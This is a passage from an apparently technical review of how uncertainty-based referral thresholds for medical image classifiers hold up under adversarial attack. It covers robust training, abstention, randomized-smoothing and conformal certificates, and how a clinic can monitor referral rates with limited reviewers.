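Alignment on the logarithmic scale is clearly essential. The special attack on the evidence seems unnecessary, since an ordinary attack on the label gave a better AUGRC at almost the same accuracy. Much of the gain comes from AWP, an older technique. Without AWP, EV-AT had a higher (worse) AUGRC than the 7.93% that plain adversarial training scored with the same augmentation.

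The choice of score also made some difference. When every method used predictive entropy and the attack was 100 steps of PGD, EV-AT's average AUGRC was 7.99%, compared with 8.49% for TRADES with AWP. Most of that improvement came from clean images. On attacked images alone, the figures were 13.1% and 13.4%. A clinic that sets its threshold on entropy can expect a smaller benefit under attack than the headline result.

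Robust training also makes a network less accurate when nobody is attacking. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, each of these networks misclassified at least 11% of clean images, compared with about 6.5% for Geifman and El-Yaniv's ordinary network in 2017. For a clinic with little reason to fear an attack, the added errors could outweigh the protection.

None of the data were medical. The final tests also used attacks on the label, so they don't show how well EV-AT would resist an attack that changes the entropy but not the diagnosis.

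### A similar method for CLIP

Lu and colleagues developed a related defence for CLIP, the image model whose entropy often fell under attack. CLIP gives each pairing of an image and a class description a similarity between −1 and 1. Their method, UCAT, turns each similarity into a Dirichlet parameter:

α = exp((similarity + 1) / 0.07)

UCAT then fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder. One term in the loss rewards the correct label on the attacked image, and another penalises the difference between the Dirichlet distributions for the attacked and clean images. Unlike EV-AT, which trains a network for a fixed set of classes, UCAT is designed to preserve CLIP's ability to recognise classes absent from the fine-tuning data.

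UCAT's accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 30.6% over 16 image collections, almost the same as the best earlier method's 30.5%. On clean images it averaged 54.2%, compared with 49.9% for that method, but this was still well below the original CLIP's 64.5%. In a test with stronger attacks, UCAT's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than earlier methods' did, and its uncertainty scores detected errors better. Lu and colleagues did not measure coverage at a fixed risk, so it is unclear how many cases the model could answer in a clinic.

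The alignment penalty uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose value depends on which distribution comes first. Accuracy under PGD was 32.2% with the attacked distribution first and 25.0% with the clean one first. Aligning ordinary softmax probabilities instead gave about 30% in either order, and clean accuracy was about nine percentage points lower than with UCAT.

UCAT failed on the one medical dataset, images of lymph-node tissue. It classified 51.2% of clean images correctly, about the same as the original CLIP, and 29.5% under AutoAttack. An earlier method scored 48.0% under attack, but only 49.9% on clean images. With only two classes, a classifier that gives nearly every image the same label would produce similar numbers, so the earlier method's score under attack probably doesn't reflect useful robustness. Lu and colleagues think UCAT did badly because CLIP is poor at recognizing such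 images to begin with, which leaves little for the alignment to preserve.

UCAT also made CLIP more uncertain about clean images, so an old value of τ would refer more of them.

### The price of abstaining

A classifier can also resist attacks by abstaining more often. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) defines two kinds of error. Natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. Adversarial error is the share of images that an attacker can alter so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. Abstaining on an attacked image does not count as an adversarial error, so a classifier that always abstains has an adversarial error of zero and a natural error of 100%.

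Their simplest defence starts with an adversarially trained network and abstains on any image within distance γ of the decision boundary. Because that distance is hard to calculate, the system runs its own attack on each incoming image and abstains if a change of size γ alters the label.

To get a wrong answer past this rule, an attacker has to cross the boundary and then travel a further γ. The attack can therefore succeed only on images that start within ε − γ of the boundary, or that the network already gets wrong. If F(r) is the share of images that are wrong or within r of the boundary, then

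natural error = F(γ)
adversarial error ≤ F(ε − γ)

Raising γ lowers the limit on adversarial error and raises natural error. Laidlaw and Feizi also trained a network with an extra output for abstaining. Its loss on an attacked image is

(−ln p_correct) · (−ln p_abstain)

which is small if the network gives a high probability either to the right class or to abstention. They add this to the ordinary loss on clean images, with a weight λ. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for attacks of up to eight grey levels.

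| Rule | Correct on clean images | Abstained | Wrong | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Abstain within 4 grey levels of the boundary | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Abstain within 8 grey levels | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| Joint training, λ = ½ | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| Joint training, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

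Joint training was only slightly better than the distance rule on natural and adversarial error rates, but the difference would be larger in a clinic. With λ = ½, the jointly trained network had a selective risk of 2.0% on clean images, compared with 10.0% for the rule with a distance of four grey levels. Natural error obscures this difference because it counts a referral and a wrong diagnosis as equally bad. Both systems would still have sent about a third of ordinary cases to reviewers.

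In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved that the trade-off is unavoidable under such definitions. They keep the decision boundary fixed and enlarge the region where the classifier abstains. Natural error rises because the classifier now abstains on some clean inputs it had classified correctly, while adversarial error falls because it also abstains on some attacked inputs it had misclassified. This holds for any added region that contains both kinds of input.

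Their worked example has two equally common classes and one measurement, which follows an exponential distribution with a rate of 1.5 in one class and 0.5 in the other. An attack changes the rates to 1.2 and 0.7. With the boundary at about 1.10, where the clean classes are equally likely, the error rate is 31% on clean inputs and 40% on attacked ones. Abstaining between 0.8 and 1.5 lowers the error rate on attacked inputs to 30% but raises it on clean inputs to 41%, because abstentions count as errors only on clean inputs.

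Out of 1,000 clean cases, the classifier originally gets 308 wrong. With abstention, it refers 197 cases, including 90 of the errors, and leaves 218 errors unflagged. If a referral is a fifth as bad as an error, the total harm falls from the equivalent of 308 errors to about 257, so abstaining helps even without an attack. The theorem is correct, but it does not prove that extra safety always makes a clinic's ordinary care worse.

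### Why rejection cannot be free

Counting every rejection of an attacked image as a success also lets a useless defence score well. A defence could recognise the exact images in a clean test set and reject everything else. Its natural error would be unchanged, and its adversarial error would be zero because it rejects every perturbed image. In a clinic, every new scan has its own noise and positioning, so the same defence would send every patient to a reviewer.

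Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, found a milder version of this in a defence called confidence-calibrated adversarial training. On handwritten digits, it rejected only 1.8% of clean images and had 75.5% robust accuracy when rejecting attacked images carried no penalty. But they could make it reject 99.3% of the test images by changing each pixel by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five grey levels. An attacker could therefore flood the reviewers with rejected images while barely altering them.

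They therefore charge for rejection according to the size r of the perturbation. One version charges the same as for an error up to some small size and nothing beyond it. Another lowers the charge gradually:

rejection loss = (1 − r/ε)^t

With ε = 8 grey levels and t = 2, the loss for rejecting a clean image is 1, the same as for an error. The loss falls to 0.56 for rejecting an image changed by two levels, and to 0.06 for one changed by six. For each image, the total robust loss is the largest loss an attacker can cause, whether through an error or a rejection.

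Chen and colleagues also tested a rule much like Laidlaw and Feizi's distance rule. It runs a short PGD attack on each incoming image and rejects the image if the label changes. To see why this can help, suppose every image is at least six grey levels from the boundary and the classifier rejects anything within two. After an attack of four levels, an image is still at least two levels from the boundary, so the classifier can answer correctly. After an attack of eight levels, an image that crosses the boundary is at most two levels past it, so the classifier rejects it instead of giving a wrong answer.

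The table shows the average total robust loss on CIFAR-10 for attacks of up to eight grey levels. The two confidence thresholds, the label-change rule and the confidence-calibrated defence each reject about 5% of correctly classified clean images.

| Defence | Charge only for rejecting clean images | Also charge for changes up to 0.4 grey levels | Gradual charge, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-calibrated training | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
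| Plain adversarial training, confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| TRADES, reject if the label changes | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 |

A loss of 1.000 means that the attacker could cause either an error or a rejection with the full penalty on every test image. The other defences' losses barely change when rejecting tiny perturbations is penalised, so their scores do not depend on needless rejection. But the best of these defences still fails on about 43% of images, and it has to run an attack on every image before answering, which takes much more computation than calculating an entropy.

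These referral penalties only partly suit a clinic. A lower penalty for heavy damage makes sense because even a good classifier may be unable to read the image. But a reviewer's time costs the same whether the image has changed by two grey levels or eight, so a clinic could set a minimum penalty equal to the cost of a review. It could apply these penalties only in testing, because it normally has no clean original for measuring the damage to a patient's image.

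The results also show that a confidence threshold can hold up against attacks of the size used in training and fail completely against attacks a third larger. On handwritten digits, plain adversarial training with a confidence threshold had a loss of about 0.08 when attacks stayed within 0.3 on the pixel scale, the size used in training, and a loss of 1.000 when the limit was 0.4. On the same kind of network, the loss for the rule that rejects an image if its label changes rose from 0.04 to 0.10.

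## Guaranteeing the referral decision within a stated bound

Attack tests can reveal that a threshold fails, but passing them doesn't prove that it holds, because someone may later find a stronger attack. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to an image up to a stated size can alter a particular output. Most certificates cover only the predicted label. Engineers can extend them to the referral decision, but only for some patients and very small changes.

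### Averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and averages the classifier's predictions on them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved that, for any classifier, this protects the label against all changes to the image within a limited Euclidean length.

The copies of the original image form a cloud around it, and the copies of an altered image form a second cloud whose centre is a distance r away. If r is small compared with σ, the two clouds mostly overlap, so the average predictions can't differ much. Let p be the averaged probability of a class. After any change of length r or less, it stays between

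Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The worst case is a network that gives the class probability 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, and an attacker who moves the image perpendicular to that boundary.

The original method gave each noisy copy one vote for a label. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, object that a vote with 51% confidence then counts the same as one with 99%. Suppose 95% of the copies vote for melanoma in a two-class task, and every vote has 51% confidence. The label is certified against changes of up to about 1.6σ, but the averaged probability of melanoma is only about 0.51, so a clinic would want a person to review the case. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the certified distance correlated very little with the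 network's confidence. Kumar and colleagues therefore average the probabilities instead of counting votes, and certify that the average stays above a chosen level.

### A referral guarantee for two classes

The same bounds give a guarantee for an entropy threshold. With two classes, σ = 0.5, r = 0.25 and τ = 0.5 nats, the classifier answers when the larger averaged probability is above 0.80. Since r/σ is 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84, the limits are Φ(0.34) ≈ 0.634 and Φ(1.34) ≈ 0.910.

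| Larger averaged probability | Entropy (nats) | Decision | After any change up to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.634 | Above 0.66 | Refer | Still referred |
| 0.634 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.66 | Refer | No guarantee |
| 0.80 to 0.910 | 0.30 to 0.50 | Answer | No guarantee |
| Above 0.910 | Below 0.30 | Answer | Still answered, with the same diagnosis |

A clinic sees only the image it receives, which someone may already have altered. The bounds work in both directions, so if the received image has an averaged probability above 0.910, the original would also have been above 0.80. A clinic can therefore lower τ from 0.50 to 0.30 nats to catch every case it would have referred from the original image at 0.50. It then also has to review all the unaltered cases between those two values.

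Some of the cases without a guarantee can get one if engineers use more than the average. Suppose half the noisy copies give a probability of 0.82 and the other half 0.94, for an average of 0.88. Using the average alone, an attack might lower it to 0.75. But if no copy scores below 0.82, only the extra 0.12 is at risk, and the lower limit becomes

0.82 + 0.12 · Φ(0 − 0.5) ≈ 0.857

so the case stays answered. This is a simple instance of the second theorem of Kumar and colleagues, which divides the scores into many levels. They prove upper limits too, which a guarantee of continued referral needs, but their experiments cover only the lower ones.

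The requirements are stricter with more classes, because any probability lost by the leading class may spread over all the others. With five classes and the same τ, σ and r, the leading class needs an averaged probability of about 0.958 to guarantee that the system will still answer automatically.

The guarantee covers only the averaged classifier, so a clinic has to use that classifier for its patients. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 127 grey levels. The network has to be accurate on images that noisy, which usually means training it with the same noise.

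### The allowance for sampling error

No one can average over infinitely many noisy copies, so the clinic has to estimate p from a sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. With m copies and a failure probability of α, the estimate is too high by no more than

√(ln(1/α) / 2m)

except with probability α, and the same limit applies to estimates that are too low. Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, which gives an allowance of about 0.006. The table shows how the allowance changes the limits in the two-class example.

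| Copies per image | Allowance | Answer guaranteed above | Referral guaranteed below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.186 | Never | Never |
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.969 | 0.575 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.929 | 0.615 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.916 | 0.628 |

With 100 copies, the allowance is so large that no patient gets a guarantee in either direction. Tighter inequalities would help somewhat, but a useful certificate still takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the network per image. The runs are independent, so a hospital with enough processors can do them all at once.

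### Conformal prediction as a referral rule

Conformal prediction's guarantee applies to patients as a group, not to a single image. The method returns a set of possible labels, and engineers choose how often the set must contain the correct one, say 90% of the time. Papers on the method call this rate "coverage", but "inclusion rate" avoids confusion with a selective classifier's coverage.

Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, describe the standard conformal procedure. For each calibration case, engineers compute a score, such as one minus the probability the network assigns to the correct label. With 99 cases and a 90% target, they sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. For a new patient, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the cut-off. If the new case comes from the same source as the others,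 its correct label's score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 scores, so the label has a 90% chance of being in the set. This assumes the cases are exchangeable, meaning they could swap places without changing any of the probabilities.

The clinic can use this as a referral rule by answering when the set has exactly one label and referring the case otherwise. Suppose the cut-off is 0.85, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.15. The mole with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 gets the set {harmless mole} and an automatic answer. The harder case with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets all three labels and goes to a person. With two classes, this rule is the same as a threshold on the larger probability (here 0.85) or, equivalently, on entropy (here about 0.42 nats), so conformal prediction is just a way to choose τ.

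The guarantee limits silent errors, which are wrong automatic answers. Each one means that the prediction set missed the correct label, so with a 90% target, silent errors make up at most 10% of all cases on average. The selective risk, which is the error rate among answered cases, can be higher. If a two-class system answers 800 of 1,000 cases and refers the rest because their sets contain both labels, any misses must be among the 800 answers. With 100 misses, the selective risk is 12.5%. A clinic that wants silent errors in no more than 3% of cases on average can set the target to 97%. The rate could still be higher for a particular disease or group of patients, since the guarantee is an average over all cases.

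### Restoring the guarantee under attack

An attack breaks exchangeability because it raises the correct label's score on the new image, while the calibration images stay clean. Gendler and colleagues attacked ordinary conformal prediction set to include the correct label 90% of the time. They used changes of Euclidean length 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.25 on ImageNet, and the inclusion rate dropped to 27%, 29% and 38%, respectively.

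Their remedy combines conformal prediction with randomized smoothing. They average each label's score over noisy copies and apply Φ⁻¹ to the result. An attack of length r can raise this transformed score by at most r/σ, so they raise the cut-off by the same amount. In the example, the cut-off of 0.85 transforms to 1.04, and adding r/σ = 0.5 gives 1.54, which corresponds to a score of 0.938. A label now needs an averaged probability of only about 0.062 to enter the set. If the mole's averaged probabilities are again 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, its set becomes {harmless mole, atypical mole}, and the clinic refers a case it used to answer.

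Smoothing the scores produced most of the improvement in their experiments. With an unchanged cut-off, it already kept the inclusion rate under attack between 86% and 89%. A clinic could keep this cut-off, refer fewer patients and calculate the lowest inclusion rate that an attack could cause.

The proof requires exact averages, but Gendler and colleagues estimated them from 64 or 256 copies and did not allow for the error. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) point out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that this invalidates the guarantee in practice. Simply putting error limits on each estimate does not fix the problem, because the cut-off depends on every calibration case and all the estimates must therefore fall within their limits. If each of 10,000 estimates does so with probability 0.999, the chance that all of them do is about 0.00005.

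Yan, Romano and Weng instead treated the estimate itself as the score, which preserves exchangeability, and allowed for sampling error only when comparing the clean and altered versions of the new image. The corrected guarantee is valid, but at first every set contained every label, all 10 on CIFAR-10 and all 1,000 on ImageNet, so a clinic using the rule would have referred everyone. They then transformed the scores so that fewer of them lay just above the cut-off. This reduced the average set to 2.3 labels on CIFAR-10 and, with a tighter error limit, to 59 on ImageNet.

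These averages don't determine the referral rate. If every set has at least one label, an average of 2.3 labels out of 10 could mean that 14% of cases have more than one label, or that all of them do. A clinic would need to know the share of sets with exactly one label.

Other researchers have tried to avoid the looseness of smoothing. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses software that traces the effect of every allowed change to the input through the network, without adding noise. This currently works only for fairly simple networks and small changes. *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) adds known rules, such as that a stop sign must be octagonal. Suppose an attack makes a network 90% sure that a speed-limit sign is a stop sign, while a second network sees no octagon. With a rule weight of 3, the combined probability of a stop sign falls to 0.9 / (0.1e³ + 0.9), or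 about 0.31. The method suits tasks with equally dependable rules, which many diagnoses lack.

A robust inclusion rate protects only against attacks that remove the correct label from the set. An attacker can also leave the correct label in and add others (Cresswell, 2025, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*). The guarantee still holds, but reviewers get needless referrals.

### Cheaper guarantees

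*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reduced the number of noisy copies needed for reasonably small prediction sets to around 100. A few months later, *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) obtained sets of similar size with one copy.

One method adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the new image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter target. The smoothing bound holds for each patient's chance of inclusion, averaged over the noise, and provably for the average over patients too. For 90% inclusion under attack with r/σ = 0.5, the target on clean data must be Φ(1.28 + 0.5), or about 96.3%. To keep silent errors to at most 3% of cases under the same attack, the clinic must calibrate for about 99.1%. The noise must also be unpredictable, because an attacker who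 knows it in advance can break the guarantee.

A later version, presented in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), requires less computation. In ordinary use, the system approves a label if the network is confident enough on one noisy copy of the image. To choose the confidence cut-off, engineers run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 clean images, which need no diagnoses, and find the lowest cut-off that rarely approves an image without a full certificate. For a 5% limit on false approvals at r/σ = 0.5, such approvals can make up at most about 1.6% of the clean images.

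The table shows their results on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and σ = 0.5. The lower-compute version needs 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label, while the full certificate needs 2,000.

| Size of change r | Labels certified, full method | Labels approved, cheap method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% |

If a clinic referred every case that the method did not approve, the faster method at r = 0.25 would send 54% of cases to reviewers and the full method 35%. For a hospital, 2,000 runs of a network may well cost less than a specialist's time, so saving runs could raise the total cost. Running the full certificate only when the faster one does not approve a case avoids the extra referrals, but at r = 0.14 this still took an average of 829 runs per image.

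The full certificate covers each image separately, apart from a small chance of sampling error. The guarantee that needs less computation allows up to 5% of future images to be approved even though an attack has changed their label, and the rate may be higher for rare classes. This second guarantee also fails if the clean images stop resembling the calibration images, so a clinic that changes its camera would have to recalibrate.

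### Why rejecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying them

Many researchers have hoped to avoid this difficulty by training a network to recognise and reject attacked images. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this can't be much easier than classifying the images correctly.

Suppose a classifier with a reject option is robust at distance ε. It labels the clean image correctly, and for any change up to ε it either gives the right label or rejects the image. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2:

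1. If the original classifier accepts the received image, output its label.
2. Otherwise, search every image within ε/2 of the received one for an image that the original classifier accepts, and output that label.

If the attacker has moved the image by at most ε/2, the search always succeeds, because the clean image is within the search radius and the original classifier accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean one, so its label must also be right. The construction is only a proof, because the search would take far too long with a real network to be a practical defence.

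The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into one with a reject option that is robust at ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. Laidlaw and Feizi's distance rule approximates this.

The theorem gives a quick way to check claims that adversarial inputs are easy to detect. If a defence with rejection has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of eight grey levels, then there must be a classifier without rejection that has 90% accuracy against changes of four grey levels. The best known result without extra training data was about 79% at the time. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any known. Later tests completely broke many of these detectors.

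The check does not rule out that slow searches make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because the evidence suggests that the amount of training data limits robustness more than computing power does.

An uncertainty threshold is also a reject option, so the check applies to it. The best defence that Chen and colleagues tested at eight grey levels had a loss of 0.429, which implies a classifier with about 57% accuracy at four grey levels. That is well below 79%, so the result is believable. A claim that an entropy threshold stops nearly all attacks of eight grey levels while referring few clean images would imply a breakthrough in classification, so it needs much stronger evidence.

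The theorem allows a clinic to gain safety by sending more cases to reviewers, because it counts the referral of a clean image as an error. If a threshold refers 30% of clean cases and withstands every attack on the rest, the implied classifier is only 70% accurate, which is unsurprising.

### What certificates leave out

The certified changes are tiny. In a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a change with a Euclidean length of 0.25, spread evenly, shifts each colour value by about a sixth of a grey level. Finlayson and colleagues' attacks on medical classifiers changed pixels by up to about five levels. Brightening the whole photograph by one grey level, which nobody would notice, is a change with a length of about 1.5.

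Blur and new scanners usually change an image by much more than that, so these guarantees don't cover them. Increasing σ wouldn't solve this, because covering a length of 1.5 with r/σ still at 0.5 would require noise with a standard deviation three times the full range from black to white, which would leave little of the image to classify. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that such certificates usually don't cover rotating or shifting an image either, and that a certificate for one measure of distance may give little protection under another.

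Certificates can cover more natural changes. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) adds the noise to the inputs of a second network, which generates altered versions of the image. The certificate then covers the kinds of change this network has learned to produce. These could perhaps include the blur of a known camera, but not a fault missing from the network's training examples.

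A certificate therefore still assumes that the perturbation is of a known type and within a known size limit. Under that assumption, it holds whether the perturbation raises uncertainty or targets the errors. Conformal methods also need the unperturbed images to resemble the calibration images.

An answer can also be stable and wrong. In the ImageNet results at r = 0.25, the full method certified 64.9% of labels, but only 53.6% of all images had a label that was both certified and correct. About one in six certified labels was wrong, and nearly one in three was wrong with a larger network. A classifier that gave every patient a 95% probability of being healthy would pass the two-class test for everyone, since 0.95 is above 0.910, but would miss every case of disease. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't ensure that confidence matches the chance of being right.

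An image already altered by an attack can have a certificate too. If the attack moved the image far enough past the decision boundary, the certificate applies to the wrong diagnosis. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only dependable signal is a missing certificate, which a clinic could treat as a reason to refer. They also warn that an attacker can use certified distances to rule out places to search, so a clinic should show them only to people it trusts.

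## Running the threshold with limited reviewers

A referral threshold protects patients only if someone has time to review the cases it refers. Suppose a clinic's classifier reads 1,000 cases a day and refers 20% of them, and the reviewers can review 250 a day. On a normal day they get 200 referrals and could take 50 more. One scanner supplies 300 of the cases, so about 60 referrals come from it and 140 from the other machines.

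Suppose the classifier still makes 100 errors per 1,000, with 70 referred and 30 silent. This scanner then accounts for 21 of the referred errors and 9 of the silent ones. The table shows what could happen if noise affects only this scanner. It assumes that the noise creates no new errors and, in the last two rows, that half of the scanner's 21 referred errors go unreviewed.

| Effect of the noise | Referrals from this scanner | All referrals | Cases left waiting | Silent errors |
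|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 200 | 0 | 30 |
| Referral rate rises to 60% | 180 | 320 | 70 | 30 or fewer |
| Referral rate falls to 10% | 30 | 170 | 0 | About 40 |
| 30 cases leave the review queue and 30 others join | 60 | 200 | 0 | About 40 |

If the referral rate rises, the backlog grows by 70 cases a day and reaches 350 after five days. Once an engineer repairs the scanner, the reviewers can clear only 50 backlogged cases a day, so the backlog lasts another week. The clinic could avoid it by raising τ until only 250 cases qualify, but the new τ would apply to every machine. The noisy scanner might then account for 150 of the 250 referrals, leaving 100 for the other machines, down from 140, although nothing is wrong with their images.

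If the referral rate falls, the service looks better because coverage rises from 80% to 83% and the reviewers finish early, but the selective risk rises from 3.75% to about 4.9%. In the last row, the clinic's referral statistics don't change.

### Alarms for each device

The clinic needs an alarm for low referral rates as well as high ones, and a separate alarm for each device. If chance alone caused the daily variation, the total would have a standard deviation of about 13 around its average of 200. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off below 162 or above 238, so it would miss the drop to 170. For the single scanner, the same rule gives limits of about 39 and 81, so counts of 30 and 180 would both set off the alarm.

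Devices that supply few cases need to be checked over a longer period. A camera that supplies 30 cases a day should produce about six referrals, and a day with none is still within three standard deviations, so a daily check can't detect a drop. Over five days, the limits are about 15 and 45 referrals. Even then, if the camera's true referral rate fell from 20% to 10%, the weekly alarm would go off only about half the time.

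Real counts vary more than this because the mix of patients changes from day to day, so the clinic should widen the limits to fit each device's history. It should also compare new counts with a fixed period, such as the weeks when it validated τ, because a baseline that moves with the latest data will follow a slow drift and never trigger the alarm.

These alarms miss attacks on a few chosen images and shifts in which as many scores rise above τ as fall below it. Plotting all the scores from a device, instead of counting those above τ, can reveal some of these shifts, because random noise usually spreads the scores out. However, the plot doesn't change if errors and correct answers swap scores.

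### Random review of answered cases

The clinic can find silent errors only by having someone review cases the classifier answered. It could use its 50 spare reviews each day on a random sample of these cases. At a selective risk of 3.75%, the reviewers would find about two errors a day.

Fifty random reviews a day are enough to measure the clinic's overall error rate within a few weeks, but they are slow to expose one bad scanner. After the referral rate falls to 10%, the scanner supplies 270 of the 830 cases answered each day, so about 16 of the 50 reviews are of its images. In ten days, reviewers would expect to find 12 errors among 160 of its cases, compared with six at the normal error rate. A scanner with the normal rate would produce 12 or more about 2% of the time, so the clinic would have good reason to investigate. By then, about 105 additional errors would have gone out. If an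 alarm has already pointed to the scanner, the clinic can use all 50 daily reviews on its cases and collect the same evidence in just over three days.

Random review works whatever the direction of the noise, and it would eventually detect the equal exchange that does not show up in any count. However, it is slow to find missed cases of rare disease. If one answered patient in 200 has a condition that the classifier missed, 50 reviews a day will find one such patient about every four days. Reviewers should also read these cases without seeing the classifier's answer, since they might otherwise agree with it too readily.

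Random reviews of answered cases are most useful when referrals rise suddenly, because that is when the clinic most needs to know whether those cases are still safe. A clinic under pressure will be tempted to drop these reviews first, since they take time away from referred cases. When referrals reach 320 a day, keeping the 50 random reviews leaves room for only 200 referred cases, and the backlog grows by 120 a day instead of 70.

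### Checking images before the classifier

A separate image-quality check can stop black, missing or badly blurred images before the classifier produces an answer. This matters most when heavy damage makes the classifier confident again, as in the MedGemma tests. The clinic can often repeat the scan without using specialist time. The check misses adversarial changes too small to see and images that look sharp but differ from the calibration data, like those from the high-contrast camera.

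*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more ambitious version called TRUECAM, which helps pathologists tell two types of lung cancer apart on microscope slides. Software cuts each slide into as many as tens of thousands of small tiles. TRUECAM first checks whether the slide resembles the training data, then discards ambiguous tiles and uses conformal prediction to give one cancer type or abstain.

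To find ambiguous tiles, the researchers sorted the training tiles into three groups by appearance. One group came mostly from slides of the first cancer type and another mostly from slides of the second. The third was mixed and contained two thirds of the tiles. Discarding the mixed group improved accuracy per patient by 2.8% on slides from the original source and 8.1% on slides from another source, whereas discarding the same number of tiles at random reduced accuracy. A pathologist who examined two slides found that the ambiguous regions were mainly inflamed, dead or supporting tissue, which is of little use in identifying the type of cancer.

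With a target inclusion rate of 95%, the system abstained on about 15 patients and misclassified fewer than four, compared with 14 for the original network. Part of that gain comes from the better network and the discarded tiles rather than from the referrals.

The inclusion rate depended on the initial check. When Zhang and colleagues mixed in an equal number of out-of-scope slides and turned the check off, the rate dropped to 47.7%. That is almost exactly half of 95%, as expected if half the slides (non-cancerous lung tissue, for example) have no correct answer among the two choices. With a check that caught 98% of the out-of-scope slides, the rate recovered to 93.1%.

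But that check also excluded 13.1% of the valid slides. Suppose 10 of the clinic's 1,000 daily cases were out of scope. A check this strict would catch nearly all 10 but also exclude about 130 valid cases. The classifier would have answered about 104 of those, so total referrals would exceed 300 and the clinic would be over its limit every day. Larger pathology networks separated valid from out-of-scope slides better, with an AUROC of up to 0.993 compared with 0.960, so they should exclude fewer valid slides.

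TRUECAM also corrects for out-of-scope slides that get past the check by abstaining more often as their share grows. This kept the inclusion rate close to 95% in every mixture tested, but protecting accuracy this way takes more of the reviewers' time. Zhang and colleagues did not test the system with pathologists reviewing the abstentions, so their results don't show how well it would work with a limited staff.

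### Referral when reviewers are busy

Chow's rule treats the cost of a review as fixed, but a review costs more when other patients are waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best rule for a language model that can pass questions to a limited group of experts. If C_e is the cost of an error, b the number of cases already waiting and M(b) the full cost of adding one more, the system should refer a case when

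chance of being right < 1 − M(b) / C_e

M(b) includes the review itself and the extra waiting it causes for later cases. It also depends on how much time is left in the period the system is planning for.

With an error cost of 5 and a review cost of 1, the cut-off is 0.8, as before, when the queue is empty. If there is a backlog and one more referral adds a unit of waiting cost, M(b) is 2 and the cut-off drops to 0.6. A case where the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right would then be answered automatically, although it would go to an expert if the queue were empty.

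This policy is best if a given confidence level always has the same accuracy, as Saketos and colleagues assume. The clinic's noisy scanner breaks that assumption. Its images fill the queue, so the rule accepts less certain answers, and the noise may have made those answers less accurate than their confidence suggests. The rule also assumes that experts are always right.

The system has to learn how accurate its answers are at each confidence level, but it gets labels only for the cases it refers to an expert. If it overestimates the accuracy at one level early on, it stops referring those cases and never receives the labels that would correct the estimate. The researchers' algorithm avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy. With 50,000 questions planned and a cut-off of 0.8, it needs about 60 reviewed answers at one confidence level, all correct, before it accepts any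 answer at that level without review.

The tests used mathematics problems and medical exam questions. On the medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts finished each question before the next arrived, but it became essential for keeping costs low once the experts were slower. Nothing makes the algorithm keep checking a level it has accepted, so a clinic would still need random reviews to notice a later drop in accuracy.

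Reviewers also differ in skill and in how many cases they can take. The method in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) estimates how likely the classifier and each expert are to be right about each case. It then assigns a whole batch at once to minimise the expected loss from errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit.

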